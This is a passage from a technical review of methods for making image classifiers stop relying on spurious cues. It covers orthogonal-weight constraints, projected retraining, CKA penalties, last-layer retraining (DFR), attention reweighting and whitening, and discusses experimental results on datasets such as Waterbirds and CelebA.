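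| What the constraint applies to | Condition | Dimensions removed from the layer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, flattened into one long vector | The products of matching old and new weights sum to zero | 1 |
| A layer's strongest input directions | W·v = 0 for each forbidden direction v | 256 for each v |
| The inputs of a second model | The model receives (I − VVᵀ)x instead of x | 256 for each column of V, in the first layer only |

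The flattened version imposes a single equation, however large the network is. The layer-wise version is much stricter and uses the right singular vectors v₁, v₂, … of the old weights. These are the input directions the layer responds to, ordered from strongest to weakest response. If the new weights W satisfy W·v = 0 for one of these vectors v, no neuron in the new layer responds to v.

Projecting the inputs has the same effect on the first layer as the layer-wise constraint, since W(I − VVᵀ)x is the same whether we apply the projection to the weights or to the image. The two methods differ only in the deeper layers, which input projection leaves unconstrained.

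### Repeated training on image pairs

Yunis's thesis contains the fullest test of the layer-wise constraint. It treats the strongest singular directions of a trained network as its simplest features, partly because they settle early in training and matter most for the predictions. Another reason is that they are associated with linear mode connectivity. In image, speech and language networks, two copies shared their top singular vectors when there was a low-loss line between them, but not when a barrier separated them. Adding enough random noise to the weights partway through training destroyed both the connectivity and the agreement between singular vectors. Forbidding these directions should therefore push a new network away from the old solution, which is also the purpose of the barrier term in connectivity-based fine-tuning.

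The method is a form of projected gradient descent:

1. Train a network normally.
2. For each weight matrix, find the k right singular vectors with the largest singular values and add them to a list Ṽ for that layer.
3. Give the network new random weights and reset the optimiser.
4. Train again on the same data. At every step, replace the gradient ∇W with ∇W(I − ṼṼᵀ), and project the weights in the same way, because momentum could otherwise bring the forbidden directions back.
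5. Return to step 2, so that the list grows with each round.

Yunis tried this on MNIST-CIFAR, where networks normally use the digit and ignore the vehicle. The network had four layers with 256 hidden units each. Training ran for up to 50 rounds, typically with 2,000 passes over the data in each. With k = 3, fifty rounds would block 150 of the 256 input directions of a hidden layer. The last layer was exempt from the constraint because it has so few directions.

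Yunis tested which half of the image a network used by replacing one half of each test image with the corresponding half from the other class and keeping the label. If a network relies on the digit, replacing the digit should make it misclassify almost every image, while replacing the vehicle should have no effect.

| | First round | Late rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Error with the digit swapped | nearly 100% | below 50%, close to the ordinary validation error |
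| Error with the vehicle swapped | same as the ordinary validation error | above 70% |
| Ordinary validation error | near 0% | clearly higher |

One figure caption gives the late networks' error with swapped vehicles as 60% or more. Training error stayed near zero in every round. The late networks behaved much like classifiers that look only at the vehicle and get it right about 70% of the time. The method produced this change of strategy without any information about which half was the cue.

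However, the late networks classify vehicles poorly. Shah and colleagues got 95.4% from a network that could use only the vehicles, although their architecture may have been better suited to photographs. Yunis also trained linear probes to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks at once. Accuracy rose from 65.1% with networks from early rounds to 69.3% with those from late rounds, but the late figure has a spread of 3.9 points, almost as large as the 4.2-point improvement.

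Pictures of the first layer's singular vectors show how the change happened. In the first round, the top two were digit detectors. In the middle rounds, the network used finer and finer curves within the digits. It began to use the vehicles only after the projection had removed all but the finest detail of the digits. The method therefore leads the network from the cue to the core feature indirectly, by removing one way of detecting the digit after another until the vehicle is easier to use than whatever remains.

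Neither of two controls led the networks to make significant use of the vehicles. In one, Yunis flattened the gradient and the singular directions into long vectors before projecting. The other was ordinary training with Muon, an optimiser that gives relatively more weight to the weaker directions of each gradient matrix.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) makes the result for Muon less surprising. It compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon in two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent learns the components of the solution one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while the idealised Muon learns them all at once and at the same speed, so it loses this form of simplicity bias. But a network that learns every component at once can still use the spurious cue, and the paper cites earlier work suggesting that faster learning can even increase reliance on spurious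 features.

### Orthogonal weights with the same function

The flattened constraint failed because it is very easy to meet. Two random vectors with n entries typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is about 0.0003 for a ResNet-18 with its roughly 11 million weights. Two networks with independent random weights are therefore almost exactly orthogonal before training starts, and this doesn't stop them from learning the same cue.

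Even if the new weights start out close to the old ones, a network can meet the constraint by changing weights that hardly affect its output. Suppose a neuron has one weight of 10 on the cue and 10,000 weights of 0.1 on faint inputs. Keep the 10 and change every 0.1 to −0.1. The inner product of the old and new weights is then

10·10 − 10,000·(0.1·0.1) = 100 − 100 = 0

If the faint inputs are independent and typically about ±0.01, together they contribute only about 0.1 to the output, compared with 10 from the cue. The weights are orthogonal but the neuron still detects the cue. (Yunis gives a similar example in which most of the old entries are zero. They would have to be small but not zero, because a zero adds nothing to the inner product.)

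A network can also move a computation to different neurons. For example, in a network with four hidden neurons, the first might pass on x_c and the second x_s, while the other two do nothing. The output weights are (0.5, 5, 0, 0). If the third and fourth neurons pass on x_c and x_s instead, the output weights can change to (0, 0, 0.5, 5). The old and new weights are never both non-zero in the same position, so they are orthogonal in both layers, but the score is still 0.5·x_c + 5·x_s for every image.

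Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, tested the flattened constraint on groups of networks that they trained together. If θ₁, …, θ_M are the flattened weights of the M networks, stacked as the rows of a matrix Θ, their regulariser rewards a large value of

log det(ΘΘᵀ)

For two networks the determinant is ‖θ₁‖²·‖θ₂‖²·(1 − cos²), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂. For vectors of a given length, the determinant is therefore largest when they are orthogonal. The networks were small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 in groups of five. The table shows results on heavily corrupted test images. Calibration error is the average gap between the predictions' confidence and their accuracy.

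| Type of ensemble | Accuracy, no constraint | Accuracy, orthogonal weights | Calibration error, no constraint | Calibration error, orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 54.3% | 53.7% | 17.0% | 16.6% |
| Shared early layers | 52.3% | 51.7% | 23.4% | 22.5% |
| Nearly all weights shared | 51.2% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 18.2% |

Orthogonal weights made almost no difference, whether the networks were separate or shared their early layers. When the early layers were shared, the constraint also did not make the networks' predictions more diverse. A regulariser that pushed the networks' outputs apart on images of random noise did better, reaching 57.9% accuracy with separate networks.

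The exception is BatchEnsemble, in the last row, whose members share one base network and each add only a very small set of weights. Orthogonality greatly improved its calibration, but not its accuracy on corrupted images. Mehrtens and colleagues suspect that such members have little room to express the same function with different weights. If they are right, orthogonal weights make networks behave differently only when the architecture makes it hard to satisfy the constraint without changing the function. They did not test for spurious cues, so it is unclear whether the BatchEnsemble result would help repair a classifier that relies on them.

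### Duplicate features

The layer-wise constraint closes off some of these escapes. Rearranging the neurons of the first layer changes the order of its outputs, but the layer still responds to the same directions in the image, and the constraint forbids them. (In deeper layers, rearranging still works, because the neurons that supply the inputs can change places too.)

It cannot prevent a network from finding the same cue in a different input. Suppose a layer receives the same signal s twice, as the inputs (s, s). The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but both produce the output s. In the toy model, let the backbone deliver the cue twice and let the old weights be (0.5, 5, 0), with the core feature first. The new weights (0.5, −0.05, 5.05) are orthogonal to them, since

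0.5·0.5 + 5·(−0.05) + 0·5.05 = 0

The two cue weights add up to 5, so the new classifier gives each image the same score as the old one did and fails on the same images.

Images contain many near-duplicate features. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and a lake can be recognised by its colour, texture, reflections or shoreline. This may be why the networks in MNIST-CIFAR used so many versions of the digit before they used the vehicle. A natural scene has far more versions of a feature than the limited number available for a digit on a plain background.

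### The test on a larger network

Yunis then tried the method on ResNet-18 networks trained on small ImageNet pictures, using only ten of the 1,000 classes to save time. Because the layers have very different sizes, each round blocked the directions that made up 5% of the sum of the singular values, rather than a fixed number of directions as before.

Ten rounds produced ten networks. A linear probe then used the features of all ten to classify CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset the networks had not seen. The comparison included ten networks trained in the ordinary way from different random weights, and a single network four times as wide, with 181 million weights. The last row of the table shows results for a different method, which penalises similar representations.

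| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One wide network | 25.1% |
| Ten networks from different random weights | 29.8% |
| Ten networks with projection | 30.4% |
| Ten networks with penalised similarity | 35.7% |

Projection achieved only 0.6 points more than different random weights did, with a spread of 0.3 to 0.4 points in each figure. The projected networks all started from the same random weights, so projection did have an effect, but only about as much as changing the random seed. Yunis also found that the projected networks' internal representations were about as similar to one another as those of the ordinary networks, and concluded that the projected networks were probably rediscovering the same features in a different order. Reordering cannot satisfy the constraint in the first layer, so duplicate features probably played a part there.

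The higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 shows that the ten networks together had learned more features useful for a new task. The experiment did not measure how much the networks relied on a spurious cue, so each of them may still have used the background, and a probe with access to all ten could use it too.

### Penalising similar representations

The method in the last row of the table compares what two networks do with the same images instead of comparing their weights. Let X hold one network's features for a batch of images, with one row per image, and let Y hold the other network's features. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then record how similar each network finds every pair of images. After centring the features, linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) is

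CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖·‖L‖)

It is 1 when the two tables of similarities match up to scale. Rearranging the neurons changes the order of the columns of X but leaves K as it was, so a network can't lower its CKA that way. Duplicate features don't help either. If one network represents the cue by its first copy and another by its second, both find the same images similar. (The formula printed in the thesis has its transposes the other way round, which would make it depend on the order of the neurons. The accompanying text describes the version given here.)

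The first network trains as usual. For each later network, the loss is

loss = task loss + γ·(average CKA with an earlier network)

with a randomly chosen earlier network for every batch and the average taken over several layers. The best results came with γ = 10 and with the penalty applied at the end of each block of the ResNet. The 35.7% is the best result from a search over layers and values of γ, which gave this method more chances than the ordinary networks had. Still, a gain of 5.9 points is far larger than the spread between runs.

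The same penalty failed for language models. Yunis trained groups of six small models on simple stories and measured their loss on Simple English Wikipedia, which uses similar words but covers different topics.

| Training method | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Different random weights | 7.68 |
| CKA penalty | 7.69 |
| Penalty on only the most similar pair of layers | 7.71 |
| Penalty on features averaged over each text | 7.72 |
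| Penalty with each word fragment as a separate example | 7.69 |
| Penalty after a random projection | 7.71 |

None of the versions beat ordinary training from different random weights. The penalty made the models' representations less similar, but the gradients of the language-modelling loss stayed as similar as before. In the image networks, the gradients had also become less similar. Yunis concludes that the language models satisfied the penalty without changing how they predict.

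CKA can fall even when the network's output stays the same. Suppose a hidden layer contains a strong cue feature, and a new network adds a stronger feature unrelated to the task, such as the position of a word in the text. The second feature dominates K, so CKA falls, but if the next layer gives that feature a weight of zero, the output doesn't change. Yunis suggests that image networks were less prone to this because a task with few classes leaves more room for different solutions, while predicting the next word uses most of a small model's capacity.

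Yunis then tried penalties and weights based on the models' outputs, either rewarding disagreement between models or giving more weight to words that earlier models had predicted badly or with little confidence. The losses were between 7.65 and 7.69, which is not a significant improvement. A reward for disagreement doesn't distinguish between a model that disagrees because it has found a better rule and one that disagrees because it is wrong.

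### Removing directions from pretrained features

The closest test to the situation of someone with a pretrained image classifier projects the inputs of a second model. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, called their method OrthoP. They kept an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 frozen and trained a small network with 100 hidden units, called a head, on its 2,048 features. They then found the strongest singular directions of the head's first layer, removed those directions from the features, and trained a second head on the rest. (Yunis describes OrthoP as a projection that doesn't use singular directions, but the paper does use them.)

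They have a proof for artificial data in which the input coordinates are independent of one another within each class. One coordinate separates the classes with a linear boundary, and at least one other separates them with a more complicated one. Under some technical conditions, an infinitely wide head relies only on the first coordinate. After OrthoP removes that coordinate, the second head relies only on the others. The result depends on this independence, which prevents any other coordinate from serving as a copy of the first within a class.

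On Waterbirds, the first head used very few directions. Morwani and colleagues mixed the features of two images, taking three directions from one image and the remaining 2,045 from the other. The head's prediction matched the label of the image that supplied the three directions 91.5% of the time, compared with 91.9% accuracy on unmixed images. It matched the label of the other image 62.5% of the time, about what chance would give, since most of the birds are landbirds.

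The second head reached 89.9%, only 0.4 points below the first, even though removing those three directions should have lowered its accuracy sharply. The remaining features evidently contained almost all the information needed to match the first head. This could be different information, about the bird rather than the background, for example, or the same information in other directions.

The two heads' mistakes suggest that they used largely the same information. Morwani and colleagues measured what share of the more accurate head's mistakes the other head avoided. It was 2.9% for two heads trained independently and 14.5% with OrthoP, so the OrthoP heads still shared about 85% of these mistakes. Within each class, the correlation between the two heads' scores fell only from 99.7% with independent training to 93.8% with OrthoP.

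The accuracy figures don't show which cue either head used. For Waterbirds, Morwani and colleagues weighted the groups by their share of the training set, so a rule based only on the background would score 95%, higher than both heads. They did not report worst-group accuracy. They tested robustness by adding random noise to the features, and averaging the scores of the two OrthoP heads gave better results than averaging those of two independent heads. But random noise is a different problem from a misleading background, such as land behind a waterbird, and averaging could also help two heads that both rely on the background.

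### Starting from pretrained weights

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that fine-tunes an image classifier with an inherited cue, keeps the classifier's own weights orthogonal to the old ones, and then tests it on images with the cue changed. Yunis gave the networks new random weights in every round. OrthoP kept its pretrained backbone frozen, and both of its heads were new. There are therefore only arguments about whether the constraint would help in fine-tuning, and most of them are against it.

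The first problem is that the constraint conflicts with starting from the pretrained weights, W₀. If the new weights have to be orthogonal to W₀ as a whole, the closest permitted weights to W₀ are all zero, because removing the component of a vector along its own direction leaves zero. In the toy model, this turns (0.5, 5) into (0, 0). The network loses everything it learned in pretraining and has to be trained from scratch with an extra restriction, usually on a small set of repair images.

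The layer-wise version removes only the strongest directions, but Yunis found these to be the most important for prediction. A repair set of about a thousand images may be too small to rebuild them. Projecting only the gradients, as GRASP does, would keep these directions, but it would also keep the old weights along them, including those that encode the spurious cue.

Strong directions can also carry the core feature. Suppose the old weights are w_c = 5 and w_s = 3, so the classifier uses the cue but gets every image right. Orthogonality requires w_s = −1.67·w_c, which makes the margin −0.67·w_c when the cue agrees and 2.67·w_c when it conflicts. No choice of w_c gets both kinds of image right. If the cue agrees in 95% of the training images, training makes w_c negative, and the new classifier is worse than the original toy model. It fails on every conflicting image and counts the bird's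 own features as evidence for the wrong class.

Blocking a direction can remove more of the core feature when fewer directions share it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove, under their assumptions about the trait and the task, that blocking one direction removes at most a fraction on the order of 1/√r of the task's gradient, where r is the number of directions over which the task is evenly spread. This is about a tenth for r = 100, but for r = 1 the whole gradient could be lost. There is some sign of such a loss in the OrthoP experiments, where removing ten directions lowered accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, from 79.7% to 71.9%.

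Even when blocking a direction removes the cue, the constraint doesn't determine which feature replaces it. MNIST-CIFAR contains only two features that predict the label, so a network that can no longer use the digit has to use the vehicle. In a photograph, the next feature might be another part of the background. In the UrbanCars experiments of Li and colleagues, repairs aimed at one cue increased reliance on the other. The method also needs a rule for when to stop. Yunis used the swap test to follow the change from digits to vehicles, but that test requires knowing the cue and being able to edit it.

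Someone who knows the spurious cue can apply orthogonality much more narrowly. In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) change a single weight in a trained image classifier. They first copy the classifier and retrain the copy's last layer to recognise the cue as a class. They then score the network's connections by their activations and gradients to find the one that matters most for this class and as little as possible for the others. Finally, they replace that connection's weight in the original classifier with a value that makes the boundary for the cue orthogonal to its old position.

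In the toy model, the corresponding edit changes only w_s and leaves w_c at 0.5. Orthogonality requires 0.5·0.5 + 5·w_s = 0, so w_s becomes −0.05. The margins are then 0.45 when the cue agrees and 0.55 when it conflicts, so the model classifies every image correctly without any fine-tuning. Setting w_c to −50 instead would also satisfy orthogonality but would ruin the classifier, so the benefit comes from choosing the right weight to edit and not from orthogonality itself.

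Hakemi and colleagues report that their edit matches or outperforms methods that retrain the network. It needs no group labels, but it needs images that show the cue so that the copy can learn to recognise it. The edit can also reduce the cue's influence without removing it entirely. They consider this an advantage because a sea background is useful evidence for a seagull as long as the correlation holds.

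## Retraining only the last layer on balanced data

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) keeps a classifier's backbone and replaces its last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed it after finding that standard training often produces good core features but gives the spurious cue too much weight in the last layer. If this weighting is the only problem, a few hundred well-chosen images should be enough to correct it.

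### The procedure

1. Train the whole network on the full training set with standard training, or take a network that someone has already trained this way. This step needs no group labels.
2. Freeze the backbone, run a held-out set of images through it and store their features.
3. Keep every image from the smallest group in the held-out set, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
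4. Standardise the features, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the retraining data.
5. Discard the old last layer and fit a logistic regression from scratch with an ℓ1 penalty. The penalty adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, which sets many weights to exactly zero.
6. Repeat the fit on ten random subsets and average the weights.

The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty, λ. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the validation set, chose the λ with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted it on the full validation set.

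Each fit uses very little data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists the size of every group. The two smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced fit uses 133 images from each of the four groups, or 532 in total. In CelebA, the smallest group is the 182 blond men, which gives 728 images. But more images may need labels than the fit uses. Finding the 182 blond men requires labelling gender in all 3,056 portraits of blond people in the validation set.

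### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The next table gives the accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues report. The averages weight each group by its share of the training set.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
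| DFR | validation set | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

DFR does about as well as group DRO while using far fewer group labels. It also depends little on how good the original classifier was. With one choice of training settings, a network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of only 24.1%, and retraining its last layer raised this to 88.0%.

The details of the procedure matter more. The table shows worst-group accuracy after various changes to it.

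| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| No ℓ1 penalty | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| All held-out images, with each group drawn equally often | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| Balanced subset of the training images | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| The same, but with the minority groups left out when training the backbone | 89.9% | 89.0% |

The third row looks like a harmless shortcut, because it uses all the data and every group still has the same influence. But in CelebA it repeats the 182 blond men many times alongside thousands of different portraits from the other groups, so the new layer can memorise them. (This version also used a different optimiser and schedule, which may explain part of the drop.)

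The last two rows show why the images used to retrain the last layer should be new to the backbone. A backbone that has already fitted the minority images produces different features for them than for new images of the same kind. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the backbone without any images of blond men and used those images only for the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose by 8 points on CelebA, but the same approach made no difference on Waterbirds. Someone who downloads a trained classifier should therefore collect new images to retrain the last layer instead of reusing the classifier's training set.

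### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

The spurious cue in Waterbirds was added artificially, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To test reliance on backgrounds, they used the nine-class dataset from Xiao and colleagues and trained new last layers on the original photographs, on versions with backgrounds from random classes, or on both.

The layer fitted to the original photographs was 92% accurate on objects against black backgrounds but only 86% accurate on objects against random backgrounds. In a direct test of reliance on backgrounds, each test image was given seven new backgrounds. The prediction stayed the same 87.5% of the time with the layer fitted to the original photographs, 92.4% with the one fitted to random backgrounds and 93.1% with the one fitted to both. The data requirements were higher here, since the experiments used up to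 45,000 images with random backgrounds.

After fitting to random backgrounds, the prediction matched the background's class on 11.2% of images with random backgrounds, down from 14.8%. If this count includes images whose object and background happen to share a class, a classifier that ignores the background would match about 11% of the time, or one in nine.

The results for texture were weaker. When an image has the shape of one class and the texture of another, ImageNet classifiers tend to classify it by texture. The "shape bias" is the share of such decisions that follow the shape. To increase it, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on a version of ImageNet repainted in random styles, which removes most of the texture information.

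| What was trained | Training images | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | original | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Last layer only | repainted | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Last layer only | both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network | repainted | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Whole network | both | 34.7% | 74.6% |

Retraining the last layer on repainted images alone produced only about a fifth of the change that training the whole network did, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 11 points. Retraining it on both repainted and ordinary images worked almost as well as training the whole network on both, but neither method changed the shape bias much.

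### Why it can work when fine-tuning does not

Images without the cue provide no gradient for the cue's weight. DFR avoids this problem by discarding the old weight and fitting a new one to images in which the cue is present but doesn't predict the label.

The repair also needs a backbone that represents the core feature well, which Izmailov and colleagues found on Waterbirds and CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, on Waterbirds, the last layer's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The toy model, which has separate terms for the core feature and the cue, is therefore a reasonable description of this network.

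To see what retraining does, suppose the core input is no longer perfect. Some birds are half hidden, so x_c equals the label in only 90% of images, while the cue x_s equals the label in 95% of the training images. If the two inputs make their errors independently and the classes are equally common, the weights that minimise the average logistic loss are

w_c = log(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

w_s = log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

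In balanced data, the cue agrees with the label half the time, so w_s = log(0.50 / 0.50) = 0, while w_c is still 2.20.

| | Standard training | Last layer retrained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w_c and w_s | 2.20 and 2.94 | 2.20 and 0 |
| Accuracy when the cue agrees | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the cue conflicts | 0% | 90% |
| Average on the training mix | 95% | 90% |

Both columns use the same two features. Average accuracy falls because the cue was informative on the training mix. The real networks show the same trade-off on a smaller scale.

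In this example a new layer fitted to cue-free images would also have worked, because each feature carries only one input. Real features often mix them. Let x_c equal the label again, and suppose the backbone delivers

f₁ = x_c + 3·x_s and f₂ = x_c + x_s

On cue-free images, f₁ and f₂ are identical, so a fit that keeps the weights small gives each a weight of 0.5. The resulting score, x_c + 2·x_s, misclassifies every conflicting image. On balanced images, the two features differ, and the best fit under the squared loss gives f₁ a weight of −0.5 and f₂ a weight of 1.5, which cancels the cue and leaves a score of x_c.

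Balanced data can also help when the whole network is fine-tuned. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned all of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on only the balanced validation images, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Both accuracies are 4 points below DFR's, but far above those from standard training on the much larger skewed training sets.

### The dispute over the cause

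Some earlier results suggested that balance was not essential. Retraining the last layer on held-out images seemed to improve worst-group accuracy even when the held-out set was as skewed as the training set. To explain this, Hill and colleagues first tested a hypothesis unrelated to balance.

One argument for retraining the last layer on held-out images starts from neural collapse, in which long training makes the features of all training images in a class converge to the class average. Waterbirds on water would dominate their class average and bias the last layer. Features of held-out images don't collapse, and a new layer fitted to them by gradient descent would slowly approach the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. In some theoretical settings, this classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy.

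Hill and colleagues tested both halves of the explanation, and both failed. They measured collapse by comparing the spread of features within classes to the spread between class averages. This measure should approach zero, but it did not, even after more than three times the usual training. The new last layer was still some way from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in each held-out group was also a poor predictor of that group's test accuracy, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on CelebA.

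The evidence against collapse may be incomplete. Hill and colleagues report 100,352 features for the ResNet-50, which is 2,048 × 7 × 7, so they seem to have measured the features before the network averages them over the image. The last layer receives the averaged features, which could have collapsed further.

In their main experiment, they varied the group ratio, the size of the minority groups divided by the size of the majority groups, from 0.05 to 1. They set the ratio separately for the training set and the held-out set and kept the total amount of data in each stage fixed. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out images to the training data of the network whose last layer was not retrained.

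Retraining helped when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and hurt when it had a lower one. This is plausible given the example with two inputs, where the best weight on the cue at a group ratio of r is log(1/r), which is 3.0 for r = 0.05, 0.7 for r = 0.5 and 0 for r = 1. Retraining at the same ratio gives the same weight. The ratio explained the results well on Waterbirds, where the worst-group accuracies with and without retraining had an average correlation of 0.93 across ratios. The correlations were less consistent on CelebA, ranging from 0.35 to 0.93.

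Retraining on a held-out set as skewed as the training set also brought no clear gain on the standard datasets. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier Waterbirds result to a held-out set that came from the validation images, which are better balanced than the training images. On CelebA, an unsuitable class-balancing method had weakened the original network, which left more room for retraining to improve it.

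Balance is therefore the best-supported explanation, but it also matters whether the backbone has already seen the minority images. In their CelebA comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted both last layers to balanced subsets of the training set, and the one whose minority images were new to the backbone did 8 points better. Hill and colleagues always retrained on new images, so their experiment could not detect this effect. They also don't explain how standard training learns both kinds of feature, which DFR depends on.

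### Skin images with coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. In the training set, 46% of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant images do. To get a balanced set, they pasted patches onto malignant images. The validation set had 240 images, 60 from each group.

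| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rises from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that had the lowest accuracy before the repair. After the repair, benign lesions without a patch have the lowest accuracy, so by the usual definition worst-group accuracy rises only to 77.7%.

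It is also unclear from these figures what the retraining corrected. The original network was equally accurate on malignant images with and without a pasted patch. If it had treated the patch as strong evidence of a benign lesion, the patch should have lowered its accuracy. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, compared with half of the retraining images, so much of the change may come from balancing the classes. After retraining, the network classified both classes more accurately with a patch than without one. One possible reason is that the new layer learned to recognise the edit, since every patch on a malignant lesion was pasted in.

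Le and colleagues then examined which features DFR kept. It had set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the discarded features responded to patches or image borders, and some of the retained ones responded only to the lesion. But DFR had also kept features that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one.

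Such features are harder to handle than the fixed mixtures f₁ and f₂ above, which a linear layer can separate by subtracting one from the other. They respond to different things in different images, so no single weight is right for every image. However, the evidence for these features comes from activation maps of selected examples, and Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate and the results may not hold for other datasets.

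### Pooling before the last layer

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, argue that the mixing happens largely in global average pooling. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces a grid of values for each feature, with one value per region of the image. Global average pooling replaces each grid with its mean, and the last layer receives only these means. A mean of 5 could come from a 6 at the bird and a 4 at the lake, or from a 2 at the bird and an 8 at the lake.

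They measured the mixing on a ten-class version of the MNIST-CIFAR image pairs. They replaced each half in turn with the same half of another image and recorded how much the output changed. If E_core and E_cue are the two changes, the core's share of the effect is

E_core / (E_core + E_cue)

averaged over images. Within a grid, the share at a single position was often close to 0% or 100%, so each position responded mainly to one half of the image. For whole grids and for the pooled features it was around 50%.

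Their repair, Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR), replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

h_j = Σ_p a_j(p)·A_j(p)

A_j(p) is the value of feature j at position p. A small attention module computes the weights a_j(p) separately for each image. The backbone stays frozen while the module and a new last layer train together on 1,000 balanced images.

| Network | Core's share of the effect on the output |
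|---|---|
| Standard training, digits don't predict the label | 95.6% |
| Standard training, digits predict the label | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an extra fully connected layer | 83.0% |
| DFR with the last convolutional layer retrained too | 85.7% |
| DAR | 95.2% |

DFR removed less than half of the digits' excess influence, and DAR removed nearly all of it. Retraining the last convolutional layer adjusts more weights than DAR does but helped much less, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain DAR's result.

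Image pairs are ideal for this method because the cue and the core feature never overlap. Chew and Wang also compared accuracy on the minority groups of six datasets, using ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights. DAR beat DFR on all six, by 3.4 points on the image pairs (79.0% against 75.6%), 2.6 on UrbanCars, 1.3 on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA. On coloured digits, where the colour covers the digit itself, it did not improve accuracy. The small gain on Waterbirds fits Wang and Lu's finding that the background's influence has usually spread to other positions well before the last layer. By then, the grid values at the bird's position contain some of the background, which can't be removed by choosing different positions.

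### Whitening the features first

A last layer can also favour the cue because of the scale of the features. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the fact that a penalty on squared weights favours features that vary a lot, since they need smaller weights to have the same effect on the score. If the cue has a standard deviation of 5 and the core feature a standard deviation of 1, a typical contribution of 1 to the score requires a weight of 0.2 on the cue but 1 on the core feature. The penalty is then 0.04 for the cue and 1 for the core feature, which is 25 times as large.

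In general, let λ_k be the variance of the features along their k-th principal direction, and v_k the classifier's weight after rescaling that direction to unit variance. The penalty is then proportional to

Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

which is smallest for classifiers that use the high-variance directions. Gradient descent without a penalty has the same preference when the classes are linearly separable, because it approaches the maximum-margin classifier.

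DFR's standardisation only partly solves this. If 100 standardised features all carry the same information about the background, their shared direction has a variance of 100, while a core feature that appears only once has a variance of 1. Whitening rescales the features and also removes the correlations between them, so every direction has a variance of 1. With 2,048 features and a few hundred images, many of the variances are too uncertain to divide by, so Holstege and colleagues first adjust them with a standard statistical correction.

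For an ordinary last layer, fitted with balanced classes but without group labels, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points compared with no preprocessing and by 23.6 points compared with standardisation. It also significantly improved results on CelebA, but made no significant difference on a text dataset where negation words are the cue.

Adding whitening to DFR helped significantly only on Waterbirds. On CelebA and the text dataset, retraining on balanced data had already moved the last layer away from the high-variance directions, so whitening had little left to correct. Whitening takes almost no extra work to try, but it assumes that the cue varies more than the core feature. If the core feature varies more, whitening would remove a helpful bias toward it.

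### Signs that the last layer is no longer the problem

When worst-group accuracy stays low after DFR, a useful first check is to compare the new layer's accuracy on its retraining images with its accuracy on new balanced images. A large gap means the layer has overfitted, and more images or a stronger penalty may help. If accuracy is low on both sets, the backbone is the likely cause. A weak backbone probably explains the poor result that Izmailov and colleagues got from a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues also started from random weights but reached 85.0% with DFR on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images.

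The backbone can also fail to learn a good core feature when the cue predicts the class almost perfectly, as happened on the image pairs. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that the colour predicted the class to varying degrees. A small network trained without this correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%.

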